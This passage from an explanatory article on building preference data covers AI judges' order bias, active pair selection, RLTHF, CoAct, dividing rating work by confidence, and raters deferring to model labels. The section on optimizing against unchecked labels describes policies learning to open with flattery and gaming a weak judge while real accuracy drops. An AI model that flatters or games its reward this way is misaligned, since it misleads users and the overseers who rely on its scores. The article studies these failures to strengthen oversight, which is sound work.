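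The judge's output from one order suggests fairly strongly that P is better, but the results from both orders show that the pair is a good candidate for human judgment. The bias toward the answer shown first is 0.90 in log-odds, so the judge would give 0.71 to whichever of two equally good answers came first. It would give 0.50 to a pair in which the answer shown second deserved 0.71. If the queue were built from one order, people would therefore get the clearer pair before the tied one.

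Showing the answers in random order takes less compute, and Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) did this with their GPT-4 judge in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. Random order prevents a consistent bias across the dataset, but each pair's probability is still biased by the order in which its answers were shown. A judge can also be inconsistent. On 50 pairs judged twice, GPT-4 gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

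### Which pairs to compare

Muldrew and colleagues reversed the usual rule by querying the pairs on which the model in training was most certain, which were those with the largest gap between the two DPO scores. Correcting a wrong prediction on such a pair changes the model a great deal. They trained two models of about 800 million parameters, one to write positive film reviews and one to summarise Reddit posts, using GPT-4 in place of human judges. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against its untrained version (for reviews) or human summaries (for posts).

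| Task and number of labels | Random | High entropy | Largest score gap | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviews, 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Reviews, 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Reviews, 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries, 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The largest-gap rule found many pairs that the model had ranked wrongly with high confidence, because a model at the start of preference training is often wrong. The same rule would correct the platform's annotator model poorly, because 100 queries in that model's top band would find only about two errors.

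*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later found no such advantage when it compared random choice with a rule that combined high entropy and the largest score gap. Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using judges that ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. Active selection gave no consistent improvement and made each training cycle about 20 times as long. That delay matters less when people supply the labels, since human time may cost far more than computation. Oh and colleagues suggest that random samples work well because modern models' answers are already so informative. They tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

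*RLTHF* takes a different approach and looks for errors in the annotator model's labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, proceed as follows:

1. A language model chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. The project trains a reward model on these choices.
3. It ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.
4. It keeps the labels at the top of the ranking and reverses those at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagrees.
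5. People judge pairs just above the reversed ones.
6. The project trains a new reward model on the corrected data and repeats.

On two preference datasets, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. It works when errors are scattered, because the reward model learns the general pattern and the errors stand out. But if the language model consistently prefers flattering answers, the reward model learns to prefer them too, and those pairs rise to the top of the ranking. People check only a few of the top pairs, fewer than 0.1% of the dataset. For 10,000 pairs, that is fewer than ten checks, and even ten checks without an error would be compatible with an error rate of 26%.

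*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses some of its queries on high-confidence labels. A model answered each reasoning problem eight times, and the most common answer was labeled preferred and the least common rejected. Some queries went to problems with little agreement among the eight answers. The rest went to problems with high agreement whose internal representations were far from those of problems the model had solved correctly. Of the high-agreement labels selected this way, 83% to 87% were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when the method instead picked the labels with the lowest agreement in the high-agreement group.

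After four rounds of 300 queries, the trained models reached these accuracies. The middle column gives the best result from three rules that used uncertainty or certainty.

| Model and dataset | Random | Best other rule | CoAct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | 34.6% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, competition mathematics | 12.1% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, physics | 9.6% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
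| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, competition mathematics | 70.9% | 70.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, physics | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

Much of CoAct's advantage comes from also training on high-agreement labels that nobody checked and on new problems that the model writes. Without these additions, Llama scored 36.4% on school mathematics, 1.8 points above choosing examples at random. It scored 12.0% on competition mathematics, no better than random choice, but 13.5% on physics, against 9.6% for random choice. GPT-5 judged the examples with access to the reference answers, so the tests do not show how well the method would work if human judges made mistakes.

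### Optimizing against unchecked labels

An error that is rare in the training pool can become common once another model is optimized against the reward model. Suppose 2% of a language model's answers open with flattery, and training on the judge's unchecked labels has led the reward model to score these answers above all others. If the software generates 50 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that it opens with flattery is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 64%. With 200 answers, the chance is 98%. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more probable. A reward model's error rate on its original pairs is therefore a poor measure of the harm it can do.

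Oh and colleagues observed this kind of failure. When they trained models against a weak judge, the models often won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. Stronger judges did less damage. Active selection generally didn't prevent the problem. The main exception was Gemma-2B trained to be harmless with the weak judge, where benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with active selection. But the random runs had a standard deviation of 14 points, so a few collapsed runs probably account for most of the difference.

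Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on. The penalty slows the drift but does not correct the reward model's scores, so people also need to judge new answers from the optimized model, including those with the highest scores. An audit of the original pairs may contain few answers of the kind that became common during training. The final test should use people or a judge that played no part in training.

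### Dividing rating work by confidence

Developers also need ratings of finished answers, for instance to check whether they are true. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) divided this work between people and an AI model. The model searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. People rated the 280 sentences for which the model's confidence was 0.62 or less.

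On those sentences, the majority of human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Replacing the model's ratings there raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. This gain may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences. At about 5.5 ratings per sentence, each net error removed took roughly 50 human ratings. By these figures, about 125 of the model's 236 errors were above the threshold, where the model's ratings were kept, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

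Two later studies tried the same idea on a wider range of tasks. In the table, "people" means the majority or most common answer among several raters.

| Study | AI alone | People alone | Change from dividing the work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | 87.7% | 80.6% | +1.6 points |
| Eight datasets, GPT-5-mini | 68.9% | 49.9% | +0.4 points |
| Eight datasets, Sonnet and Gemini | 65.3% (Sonnet) | 62.5% | −0.3 points on average |

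The second row comes from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). People were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence did not predict well which items those were. On tests of whether people could spot deception, confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level. Even on the 122 test items chosen for low confidence, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model. Sending an uncertain item to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the model to be right. The raters were not experts, and the study was too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from zero.

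In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that people were right and Anthropic's Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items. Using the correct judgment whenever either was right would have given 78.0% accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, correction and pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and recalibrating the scores did not reliably help find the errors.

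People still added more than a second model did. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Always choosing the better of a person's answer and either model's answer would have been right on 78% to 79% of the held-out items, compared with 75% for always choosing the better of the two models' answers.

### When people see the model's label

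Many annotation tools show people the model's label and ask them to confirm or correct it. This saves effort but makes people more likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence figure. On items that Sonnet got wrong, raters with this help were 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for raters without it. On items Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. Overall accuracy was similar, at 61.7% with help and 62.5% without, so a project that looked only at the average would have missed the lower accuracy on items Sonnet got wrong. When Sonnet's leading answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a dataset about lying and 16% on one about values. Shi and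 colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove cause and effect.

If the platform's staff also made about 44% fewer corrections when shown the label, they would correct 112 errors instead of 200 across 500 margin queries. The error rate estimated from an audit of the top band would be 1.1% instead of 2%. The weighted estimator would also be biased, even with the right inclusion probabilities, because it depends on people finding the model's errors.

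Jain and colleagues tested which information causes the problem, using the low-confidence sentences from their fact-checking study. When the model was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the model was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the model was right, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Dividing the work between the model and raters given only search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

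In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, seeing the evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence reduced it. Projects that show evidence should therefore keep comparing aided and unaided raters. For audits and calibration samples, it is safer to record each person's own judgment before showing them anything from the model.
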